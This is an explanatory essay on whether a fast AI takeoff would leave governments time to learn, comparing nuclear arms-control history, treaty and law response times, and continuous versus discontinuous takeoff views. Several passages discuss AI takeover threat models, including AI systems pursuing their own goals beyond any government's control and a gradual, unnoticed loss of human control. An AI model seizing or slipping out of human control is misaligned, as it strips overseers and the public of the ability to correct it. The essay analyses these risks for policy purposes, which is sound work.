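# Whether a fast AI takeoff leaves time for institutions to learn

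## What is the question, and why does the speed of takeoff matter?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. Researchers disagree about whether it would last months, years or longer, and the answer affects how governments should prepare. States took decades to learn to limit nuclear weapons, and they learned partly through crises. Some writers on AI policy hope for a similar period of learning with AI. Others fear that the first AI system able to do serious harm and the first one that nobody could stop would arrive so close together that no legislature could act in between.

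The question has become pressing because AI systems now do much of the work of building new ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. The growing share of AI research and engineering done by AI systems is usually called AI R&D automation. If that share keeps growing, AI progress could depend less and less on how fast people work, while making laws and treaties would still depend on it.

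### The argument from nuclear survival

The hopeful view rests on an argument from history that people more often allude to than write out. In premises it runs roughly like this:

- P1: Humanity built nuclear weapons before it had any institution able to govern them.
- P2: It survived, and its close calls taught governments where the dangers lay.
- P3: Governments turned those lessons into institutions, such as test bans, inspections and limits on arsenals, which made the weapons less dangerous.
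- P4: With AI, too, there will be time between the first serious harm and the point after which nobody can correct an error.
- Conclusion: Humanity can probably learn to govern AI the same way, without getting everything right beforehand.

The first three premises draw on the familiar history of nuclear weapons. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison (2023) recall that neither President Truman nor his advisers had a workable idea of how the bomb would fit into the postwar order. Over the decades of arms racing that followed, the United States and the Soviet Union discovered that they shared an interest in stopping the weapon's spread and avoiding accidental war. Almost eight decades after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and none had used one in war since 1945.

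It is unclear how much of this was learning. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet officer, Vasily Arkhipov, had to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo, which was one man's intervention rather than an institution's. Surviving once is also weak evidence. We would expect it if the odds of survival had been nine in ten, and it would not be very surprising if they had been even.

Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses ran, as the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out. This weakens a common objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology, which is that nuclear technology had a clear line and AI has none. Kissinger and Allison name two differences that seem more serious. Private companies lead the work on AI, and inspectors cannot count software as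 they count missiles. Both would make rules harder to write and check, but they would not by themselves prevent institutions from learning if there were enough time.

Of the premises, P4 is the one a fast takeoff threatens. Even Kissinger and Allison, who think the nuclear record is the best guidance available, do not accept P4. They write that arms control took decades, whereas AI is spreading at a speed that "makes lengthy negotiations impossible". They want the two leading AI powers to apply the lessons of the nuclear age on a shorter timetable.

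The question is whether governments can catch up with AI before a mistake becomes permanent. Nye (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and national security*, calls it a truism that technology moves faster than government, and this was also true of the atomic bomb. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the difficulty by imagining the last century at ten times its actual speed. In that scenario, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have pushed the Americans into a much riskier course.

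MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if everything sped up equally, the same events would only happen sooner. The problem is uneven acceleration, because people would still think, argue and hold elections at the old pace. Their second version of the thought experiment therefore keeps the century at its normal length but has everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### The learning window

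P4 describes the *learning window*, the time between the first dangerous capability and a decisive capability. The *first dangerous capability* is the earliest AI ability that can cause serious harm which society would survive, such as the ability to shut down a country's hospital computers for a week. A *decisive capability* is an ability so great that existing institutions could no longer stop or correct the AI or whoever holds that ability.

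One way the window could end is an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's AI agency, describes this in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). In his description, AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen taking on the US military. Decisive capability is a broader idea, because humans may hold it too. Chan and colleagues, for instance, worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one.

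Both the start and the end of the window may go unnoticed at the time. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so a dangerous ability may exist for months before anyone outside knows about it. As for the end, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from the moment when AI systems are openly in charge. He expects humans to lose control gradually. If they do, officials might keep drafting rules that can no longer make a difference.

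Institutions often wait for a *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that could prompt them to act. But the learning window opens when the ability exists, and the warning shot may come well afterwards or never. Institutions that wait for it lose time they could have spent learning.

The window could also be longer than pessimists fear. AI systems might become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking or mathematics long before they do so in general, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would give society more time to respond.

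### Response time

The other period to measure is *response time*, which is how long an institution needs to recognise a danger, agree on a rule, bring it into force and enforce it. It helps to consider these stages separately because each can fail on its own and each needs different measures to shorten it.

To recognise a danger, people must notice that something went wrong and settle on the right explanation. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might reply that the danger lay in the wrong people having AI, and ask for permission to go faster to build defences. The lesson people drew from the disaster would then leave the danger of superhuman AI unaddressed. An AI system that acted against its own developer would be harder to explain away than one that obeyed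 a criminal.

Governments have limited time to agree on a response to a shock. Chatham House uses the term "focusing events" for rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm, hold public attention and can overcome vetoes that block action in normal times. The 2007–08 financial crisis, for example, led to sweeping bank regulation. The chance to act passes as attention moves elsewhere, so a government that needs two years to work out what happened may no longer have the votes to act on the evidence.

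Bringing a treaty or law into force and enforcing it get less attention than the bargaining, but they can take as long. Countries have to ratify a treaty, and a law usually gives companies time to comply. Regulators then need staff, access and some means of checking compliance. In Shapira (2026), *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the firm Gladstone AI, calls a US–China treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also says no existing technology would let the United States confidently verify that China had stopped.

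One pass through the four stages produces one rule, and a first rule for a new technology is largely a guess. To learn, people have to try the rule, see where it fails and revise it, and each revision has to go through the stages again. The nuclear powers went through several such rounds. The Soviet Union flatly rejected the first American proposal, for a United Nations authority that would control atomic weapons. *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, from Stanford's centre for international security, CISAC, concludes from this history that a stable peace can take decades to establish.

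So for institutions to learn as they did with nuclear weapons, the window has to be at least twice as long as the response time, and preferably several times as long. If only one round fits, the first rule must be right. It might be, but that would take foresight, which the argument from nuclear survival gives no reason to expect. If not even one round fits, only rules that governments have already prepared could help.

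### Smooth is not the same as slow

Debates about takeoff often confuse whether AI capability rises smoothly or in jumps with how many months the rise takes. In a *continuous takeoff*, there is no sudden jump and each system is only somewhat better than the one before, but the takeoff may still be fast in calendar time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on this confusion, points out that Christiano, the best-known proponent of the continuous view, expected a gap of years between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI, but that progress with a much shorter gap would still count as continuous.

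An invented example shows how AI can advance smoothly and still move faster than a government can regulate it. Suppose that AI capability doubles every four months, with no jump and no acceleration, so that each month's best system is about 19 per cent better than the last month's. Suppose also that a decisive capability is 64 times greater than the first dangerous one, which puts it six doublings, or two years, away. The government is competent and takes three years: six months to recognise the danger, a year to agree on a law, a year to bring it into force and six months to begin enforcing it.

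| Months since the first dangerous capability | Capability (first dangerous system = 1) | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The government has not yet recognised the danger |
| 6 | 3 | The government recognises the danger |
| 18 | 23 | The legislature passes the law |
| 24 | 64 (decisive) | Companies are still preparing to comply |
| 30 | 181 | The law enters into force |
| 36 | 512 | The regulator begins to enforce it |

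The law comes into force six months too late to help, even though nothing sudden happened. This result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If capability doubled once a year, the window would last six years, long enough for the law and one revision. If the doubling time stayed at four months but the decisive level were 4,096 times the dangerous one, the window would last four years, long enough for the law but not for a revision.

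Acceleration makes the problem worse, again without any jump. In a rough calculation for fully automated AI research, Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would then take about 17 months, compared with more than 40 if each took 4.5 months.

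A jump in capability causes a different problem, because institutions get no chance to learn if the first dangerous system is also the first decisive one, however many decades of research led up to it. Continuous progress guarantees that weaker systems come first, so institutions have something to learn from, but it does not guarantee them enough time to learn.

Whether a technology arrives suddenly is a separate question from how long institutions then have to learn. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats the atomic bomb as a true discontinuity, because a fission chain reaction does not occur until many separate breakthroughs are in place. Governments still had decades afterwards to learn. AI could arrive gradually and yet leave very little time.

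### The main positions

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, sorts the older positions by whether they include a jump and whether they include an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, expects both. Christiano expects the explosion without the jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but the project interprets him as expecting an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, so governments could have very little time even without an explosion. The project's sceptic also expects neither, with doubling times of years or longer.

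Christiano has since become much more worried about timing. He now sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

Chan and colleagues think a *software-only intelligence explosion* is possible and want governments to prepare for one. In such an explosion, AI systems would sharply accelerate AI progress by improving AI software, without needing more chips. Sceptics such as the technologist Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas expect diminishing returns to make this less likely. Noah Smith (2026), who sums up the dispute in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, suspects that steady progress at the present rate may be no less dangerous. The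 brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris expect a deadly AI accident to frighten the American and Chinese leaders into negotiating directly over a slowdown, and they want the United States to have the means of enforcing a deal ready by then.

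## How long have laws and treaties taken after a dangerous technology appeared?

The United States set off the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945. It took 18 years for the Americans, the British and the Soviets to agree to stop most of their nuclear tests, and almost 27 for the two superpowers to accept any ceiling on their missiles. Rules for other dangers came sooner, and legislatures have sometimes passed a major law within weeks of a shock. Preparation and the narrow scope of the fast rules explain more of the difference than fear does, since people were badly frightened in 1945 too.

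### From Trinity to the first limits on missiles

| Date | Event | Time since Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control | 11 months |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 4 years |
| July 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes into being | 12 years |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | 17 years |
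| June 1963 | Washington and Moscow agree on a hotline | 18 years |
| August 1963 | Three powers sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty | 18 years |
| July 1968 | States begin to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years |
| March 1970 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty enters into force | almost 25 years |
| May 1972 | The superpowers sign SALT I and the ABM Treaty | almost 27 years |

The first response to the atomic bomb was quick. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* recounts that a serious debate about "international control" followed because the bomb became public so suddenly and many people in and out of government thought it might threaten human existence. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear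 industry, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to disarm first, and it was building its own bomb. By the end of the year the plan had no chance of being adopted. Officials had recognised the danger and drafted a rule in under a year, but they could not get agreement, and drafting it faster would not have helped.

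President Eisenhower tried another approach in his Atoms for Peace speech of 1953. The political scientist Joseph Nye explains in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* that the United States would export civilian nuclear technology, hoping that buyers would use it only for peaceful purposes and that the exports would give Washington some leverage over them. The IAEA grew out of the speech, but it had little to inspect until the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its inspection work 13 years after the agency was founded.

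The hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the test ban less than ten months after it. The hotline, a direct telegraph link, addressed a clear problem: during the crisis, officials in Washington had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a letter from Khrushchev. The test ban took much longer to negotiate. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and caused an international outcry. Formal talks on a ban began in 1958 but stalled for years over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow to check for underground tests. The crisis gave leaders the will to settle, and in July 1963 negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks, but only by leaving out underground tests, the hardest issue.

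The Non-Proliferation Treaty took ten years from Ireland's first proposal at the United Nations to the first signatures, and in that time France and China both tested bombs. The superpowers began the SALT talks on missile limits in November 1969 and concluded two agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences, and SALT I froze the number of launchers for five years. Large cuts took much longer. START, which required them, was signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It. It entered into force in December 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

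### What the two governments learned

Nye's *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987) argues that the superpowers never had an overall set of rules for their security relationship, but that partial rules did constrain them in some areas. Nye connects these rules to two kinds of learning: simple learning, in which a government finds better means to an unchanged goal, and complex learning, in which it discovers that its goals conflict and has to reorder them. Installing a hotline took only simple learning, while giving up most missile defences, which meant leaving one's own cities open to attack, took complex learning.

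Nye looks for knowledge that both sides came to share in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, how to control them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the kind of forces that deterrence requires. Progress in these areas was uneven. Both governments at first helped nuclear technology spread. The Americans exported reactors, and the Soviets gave China technical help with a bomb until 1959. On the arms race, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967 that missile defences would only provoke the other side into building more missiles. Kosygin rejected the idea, but five years later his government signed a treaty based on it.

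Control of nuclear weapons improved partly without negotiation. In 1962, for example, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, the limits agreed by the United States and the Soviet Union gradually came to support rough parity and weapons that could survive an attack. The general purpose was to make each side predictable to the other, so that neither had to plan for the worst.

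Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts, examined ten treaties in detail, and found that governments mostly restrict weapons they can do without. At the height of the Cold War, the superpowers held tens of thousands of warheads, far more than they thought they needed for deterrence, so they could negotiate reductions. If that fully explains the reductions, they gave up a surplus and learned rather little. The ABM Treaty is probably the best evidence against this explanation, because it limited missile defences, which were not obsolete. But it is not a clear counterexample, because neither country had defences that worked well.

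Whether the governments changed their minds or waited until they had little to give up, they needed more than two decades to agree on missile limits, and they had to survive in the meantime.

### Why the wait was survivable

The first nuclear arsenals were too small to end a civilisation. According to declassified American figures, the US had nine weapons in 1946 and about 170 in 1949. Every bomb needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which only enormous plants could produce. Bombers took hours to reach their targets, which gave leaders time to think and defenders a chance to shoot them down. Intercontinental missiles, which arrive in about half an hour, entered service only at the end of the 1950s.

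Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could easily hide something as large as a nuclear weapons programme. An American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet test within days, and President Truman announced the test within four weeks. From 1960 American satellites photographed Soviet missile sites. Satellites later made SALT I possible, because each government could count the other's launchers without sending inspectors.

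Much of this protection had gone by the time of the Cuban crisis. The United States then had more than 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union more than 3,000, and the first ceiling on missiles was still a decade away. The weapons became capable of ruining both countries well before anyone limited them. Deterrence still gave institutions time to learn, because neither government could count on disarming the other in one strike, and leaders on both sides had good reason to fear retaliation.

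Luck also contributed, though it is hard to say how much. On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, dropping two hydrogen bombs, each more than a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One of them went through nearly every step of its arming sequence as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in a 1969 memorandum that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. An explosion would probably not have ended the world by itself, but it might have frightened governments into acting sooner, or officials might have mistaken it for a Soviet attack. Few people could learn from the near miss because the government kept the memorandum secret until 2013.

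### Response times, stage by stage

Other rules took very different amounts of time, and the delays came at different stages. Each duration below starts at the end of the previous stage.

| Rule | Start of the clock | To a formal proposal or talks | To a final text | To entry into force | To application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission's white paper, February 2020 | 14 months | 38 months | 2 months | 6 months for the first bans; 40 and 48 months for the high-risk duties |
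| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chlorine attack at Ypres, April 1915 | 65 years | 12 years | almost 5 years | 26 years until the last declared stockpile was gone |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Fallout from the Pacific test, March 1954 | 4 years 8 months | 4 years 9 months | 2 months | At once |
| Montreal Protocol | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | 19 months | 9 months | 15 months | 6 months |
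| Convention on Early Notification | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | 25 days | 4 months | 1 month | At once, but no body enforces it |
| PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 8 days | 5 weeks | Same day | At once, for most powers |
| CARES Act | World Health Organization declares a pandemic, March 2020 | 8 days | 8 days | Same day | About 2 weeks to the first payments |

The length of the delay depends on the starting date, which is debatable. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years later, so their response no longer looks fast if it is measured from that warning.

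The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, though no single disaster had prompted it. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had not covered. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the act entered into force in August 2024. Companies were supposed to comply with the rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, from August 2026, with another year for AI built into regulated products. In July 2026, days before the first deadline, an amending law moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The last of the act's duties will therefore apply more than seven years after the proposal.

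It would be unfair to blame bureaucracy for all of that. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The Commission acted early by the standards of most technologies, and legislators had to redraft halfway through as a result.

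A full ban on chemical weapons took far longer. Ten years after the attack at Ypres, states agreed in the Geneva Protocol not to use such weapons in war, but they could still make and store them. Negotiations on a full ban began in 1980 and produced a text in 1992. The convention entered into force in 1997, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in 2023. Bennett's interviewees regarded the convention's existence as close to miraculous. Many countries owned the weapons, industry used the same ingredients, and members had to accept intrusive inspections and a deadline for destruction. Bennett gives much of the credit to timing. Several powerful states pushed for the convention at once, and the negotiators finished in the early 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended and governments were unusually willing to agree on arms control. The convention is an awkward precedent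 to rely on because governments can't plan for such conditions.

### What is a normal response time?

Averages help show which of these cases are unusual. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) calculates that EU laws completed in the 2019–24 parliamentary term took an average of 17 months when Parliament and the member states agreed at first reading, and 39 months when they needed a second. The AI Act took about 38 months even though it passed at first reading. Older figures from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, range from 1.8 months for the fastest EU law to 13 years for the slowest. A similar average for the United States would be less informative, because most bills expire at the end of the two-year Congress in which they were introduced.

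*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) collects negotiating times for five groups of international agreements and uses them to estimate how long a US–Chinese agreement on AI training might take. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* covers the next stage, from agreement to legal effect.

| Kind of rule | Interval | Time | Source |
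|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws agreed at first reading, 2019–24 | Proposal to adoption | 17 months (mean) | European Parliamentary Research Service |
| EU laws agreed at second reading, 2019–24 | Proposal to adoption | 39 months (mean) | European Parliamentary Research Service |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | Start of talks to signature | 2.9 years (mean) | Guest |
| Those on security that a great power proposed | Start of talks to signature | 3.2 years (mean) | Guest |
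| US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms agreements | Start of talks to signature | 3.4 years (mean) | Guest |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | Start of talks to signature | 3.9 years (mean) | Guest |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | Start of talks to signature | 9.4 years (mean) | Guest |
| 21 treaties mainly on subjects other than intellectual property | Agreement to entry into force | 1.9 years (median), 3.4 (mean) | Knowledge Ecology International |
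| 29 intellectual property treaties | Agreement to entry into force | 3.6 years (median), 4.1 (mean) | Knowledge Ecology International |

Together, these figures suggest that a typical multilateral treaty takes roughly five or six years from the first session to legal effect, though they come from different samples. Guest weights his five groups to get 4.5 years for the negotiation alone. He guesses that frightened governments would need about four years to sign an agreement on AI, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight, and would probably start following it within six months after signing.

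The expected time should be longer than the averages, for two reasons. First, the averages leave out treaties that failed. Governments finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force, because every state with nuclear weapons has to ratify it first. India and Pakistan blocked a ban on producing fissile material for bombs. Second, the averages count only from the start of formal talks. Bennett found that in most cases officials and experts had already spent years, sometimes decades, working on definitions and inspection methods.

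Signing a treaty does not end the wait either. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), an institute for nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, counts 33 states that have signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this delay by making it a political agreement, which did not need the US Senate's consent. That also left President Trump free to withdraw from the deal by his own decision, which he did in 2018.

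Enforcement may be the slowest stage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries 18 months from the start of talks to conclude their inspection agreements with the IAEA, but the richer countries in Guest's analysis took 9.4 years on average. Many treaties never reach this stage. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight of any kind. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

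Explanations differ on why they stopped. Wan and colleagues think that verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. Bennett's interviews suggest that trust makes the work smoother, but that states join arms control treaties out of interest and can do so without trust. The boom of the 1990s fits either account, since trust and common interest both grew when the Cold War ended. If Bennett is right, the outlook is a little better, because adversaries can have a common interest long before they trust each other.

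He is less optimistic about technologies with both civilian and military uses. Citing work by Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe, he reports that a technology is hardest to control when it is widespread and its military form looks like its civilian one. Inspectors then need extensive access to detect cheating, and that access exposes secrets. The one exception he gives is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system beyond voluntary declarations. He expects that efforts to regulate AI may run into the same problem.

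### What the fast cases had in common

Governments can move quickly, as they did with the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet authorities disclosed nothing for almost three days while fallout drifted across Europe. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to have experts draft new agreements. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on two conventions by 15 August, one on reporting accidents and one on emergency help. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, and 50 countries, including both superpowers, signed immediately. The notification convention entered into force a month later, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of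 a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties.

The 62 states were able to agree in under four weeks because they already had much of the text. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the new convention grew out of voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA had published in 1984 and that Soviet officials had helped draft. Negotiators mainly had to make the guidelines binding.

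The other fast cases had a similar head start. Eight days after the September 11 attacks, the US Justice Department sent Congress a draft of the PATRIOT Act containing surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. Under the CARES Act, Congress distributed about $2.2 trillion, largely through existing channels such as unemployment insurance, tax refunds and small-business loans. The Montreal Protocol built on a framework convention that governments had signed in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. That convention committed its members to cooperate and gave them a place to negotiate, though it set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

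A visible event seems close to necessary for a treaty. Bennett found that the overwhelming majority of successful arms control treaties followed a disaster or the threat of an imminent one. But such an event is not sufficient. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island was frightening and widely televised, yet no convention followed. The IAEA shifted its attention from reactor design to how people operated reactors. It created teams to review plants in 1982 and a system for sharing incident reports in 1983, and the guidelines on notification followed in 1984. The safety community may have used the first accident to prepare what it needed when the second came, although the order of events does not prove that.

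The number of parties also affects how long a treaty takes. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks took longer when more countries took part. Yet 94 delegations adopted the Chernobyl conventions by consensus. The conventions saved time because they could take effect before every country had consented. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a government could apply it provisionally before then. In Knowledge Ecology International's list of treaties outside intellectual property, the median requirement for entry into force is 20 countries.

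A coalition can also negotiate a treaty without the countries that object. In 2007, governments frustrated by vetoes in the usual UN forum began the Oslo Process on cluster munitions. According to Wan and colleagues, they committed to the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and let campaign groups take part. They met the deadline, and the resulting convention has 111 members. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and their absence would be a serious gap in a treaty on a technology they lead.

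Negotiators also agree on rules faster when the rules will expire, presumably because they fight less over concessions they can take back. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, compared a random sample of agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with a short expected life. Congress likewise put a four-year limit on many of the surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act.

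Finally, the rules adopted quickly either required little or applied to people who could not resist them. The notification convention required almost nothing of its members unless they had an accident. The CARES Act gave money away. The Montreal Protocol did impose costs, but it covered a small group of chemicals made by a few companies, and the largest producer, DuPont, had come to support limits by 1986.

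### What the fast rules left undone

After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed on two conventions about what to do once a reactor had failed. The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a review for the US Congress, points out that neither deals with operating safety or accident prevention. Some governments wanted compulsory standards and inspections, but many others, including the United States, objected that these would infringe their sovereignty and cost too much. A convention on the safety of nuclear plants entered into force only in October 1996, ten years after the one on accident notification, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

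Even the duty to notify had gaps. It applies only when radiation is likely to cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The Soviet delegation said its government had been slow to report Chernobyl because officials had not understood that the fallout would leave the country. The General Accounting Office noted that some governments feared the wording would allow the same delay again. The negotiators also left out accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report serious ones voluntarily.

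The 1963 test ban largely ended the fallout that had alarmed the public, but the superpowers went on to carry out more tests underground than in all the years before. The CARES Act helped households and companies through the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic but did much less to prevent another one. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began, but postponed its rules on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and the benefits from them.

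The Montreal Protocol is the encouraging exception. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which was too little to repair the ozone layer. But the treaty required members to review the limits regularly in light of new science, and allowed them to tighten the limits for every party without another round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996 for richer countries. This is about as close as international law has come to several quick rounds of learning, and it depended on the revision procedure in the original treaty.

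The PATRIOT Act shows how slowly a hasty law can improve without an effective way to review it. Congress passed the act in six weeks in 2001, with expiry dates meant to force a second look. Congress did review the expiring provisions, but it renewed nearly everything. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency used one section of the act to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. Most of the public and much of Congress did not know this until Edward Snowden leaked the evidence in 2013. Congress voted to end the bulk collection in June 2015, more than 13 years after passing the act.

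## Why do continuous-takeoff views expect years of survivable AI systems?

A multilateral treaty typically takes five or six years to go from the first session to legal effect, so institutions can learn from dangerous AI only if they have years to do it. Some well-informed people have expected that they would. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that weaker AI systems would transform the economy before decisive ones existed, and that people would notice. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society adopts new technology slowly, however fast researchers improve it. Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within a year, although he still regards the most dangerous systems as scaled-up versions of today's.

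### The slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made a testable prediction that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, and over eight years before it doubled in two. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano called this scenario a "slow takeoff", but it is slow only compared with one in which the one-year doubling comes first.

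Christiano reasoned that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a machine first, because it is easier to build. A slightly worse version of an extraordinarily capable AI would still be very valuable. Companies would sell it, armies would want it, and the economy would already be growing at an unheard-of rate by the time anyone built the better version. Christiano guessed that the gap between AI that could produce economic growth of about 50 per cent a year and AI that could produce 100 per cent would be years, rather than months or decades. He therefore expected the most powerful systems to arrive in a world where "everyone is already freaking out".

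In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes what a continuous takeoff would mean for governments. Researchers could test AI systems slightly below human level, officials would have time to get involved, and nobody would need to get every detail right beforehand. But many companies and states would have powerful systems at once, and none could steer the outcome alone. Bargaining would use up some of the extra time, since talks tend to take longer when more parties have to agree.

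Christiano still warned in the 2018 post that the whole process would take only a few years and that society could easily fail if it had not prepared. He also saw about a one-in-three chance that he was wrong and takeoff would be fast.

Economic history offers him some support. For the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo checked whether world output had ever doubled in any period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found no clear case in roughly the last 5,000 years, though the closest candidate, in the later Middle Ages, only narrowly misses. The evidence is weak because estimates of medieval output are little better than guesses and no earlier technology could do research on itself.

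### Smooth on which graph?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote objections to Christiano's post as he read it in September 2021, and his institute published them that November with the conversation that followed (MIRI, 2021). He thought it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large changes to come at a later date (Yudkowsky, 2021). The changes come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

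His more important objection was that a quantity can rise smoothly without anyone knowing beforehand that they should watch it or what level is dangerous. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose intelligence triples every year but which people can measure only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 points to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Researchers can see that the rate of progress was constant only after they find the right measure.

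In a comment on the published exchange, which Alexander summarises, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT language models had mostly continued an old trend in how well computers predict the words of a standard collection of text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from that score when the models would become useful. Regulators would face the same problem if they wrote a law that applied above a certain score. They could forecast when a system would reach that score, but they wouldn't know whether they had set it too high.

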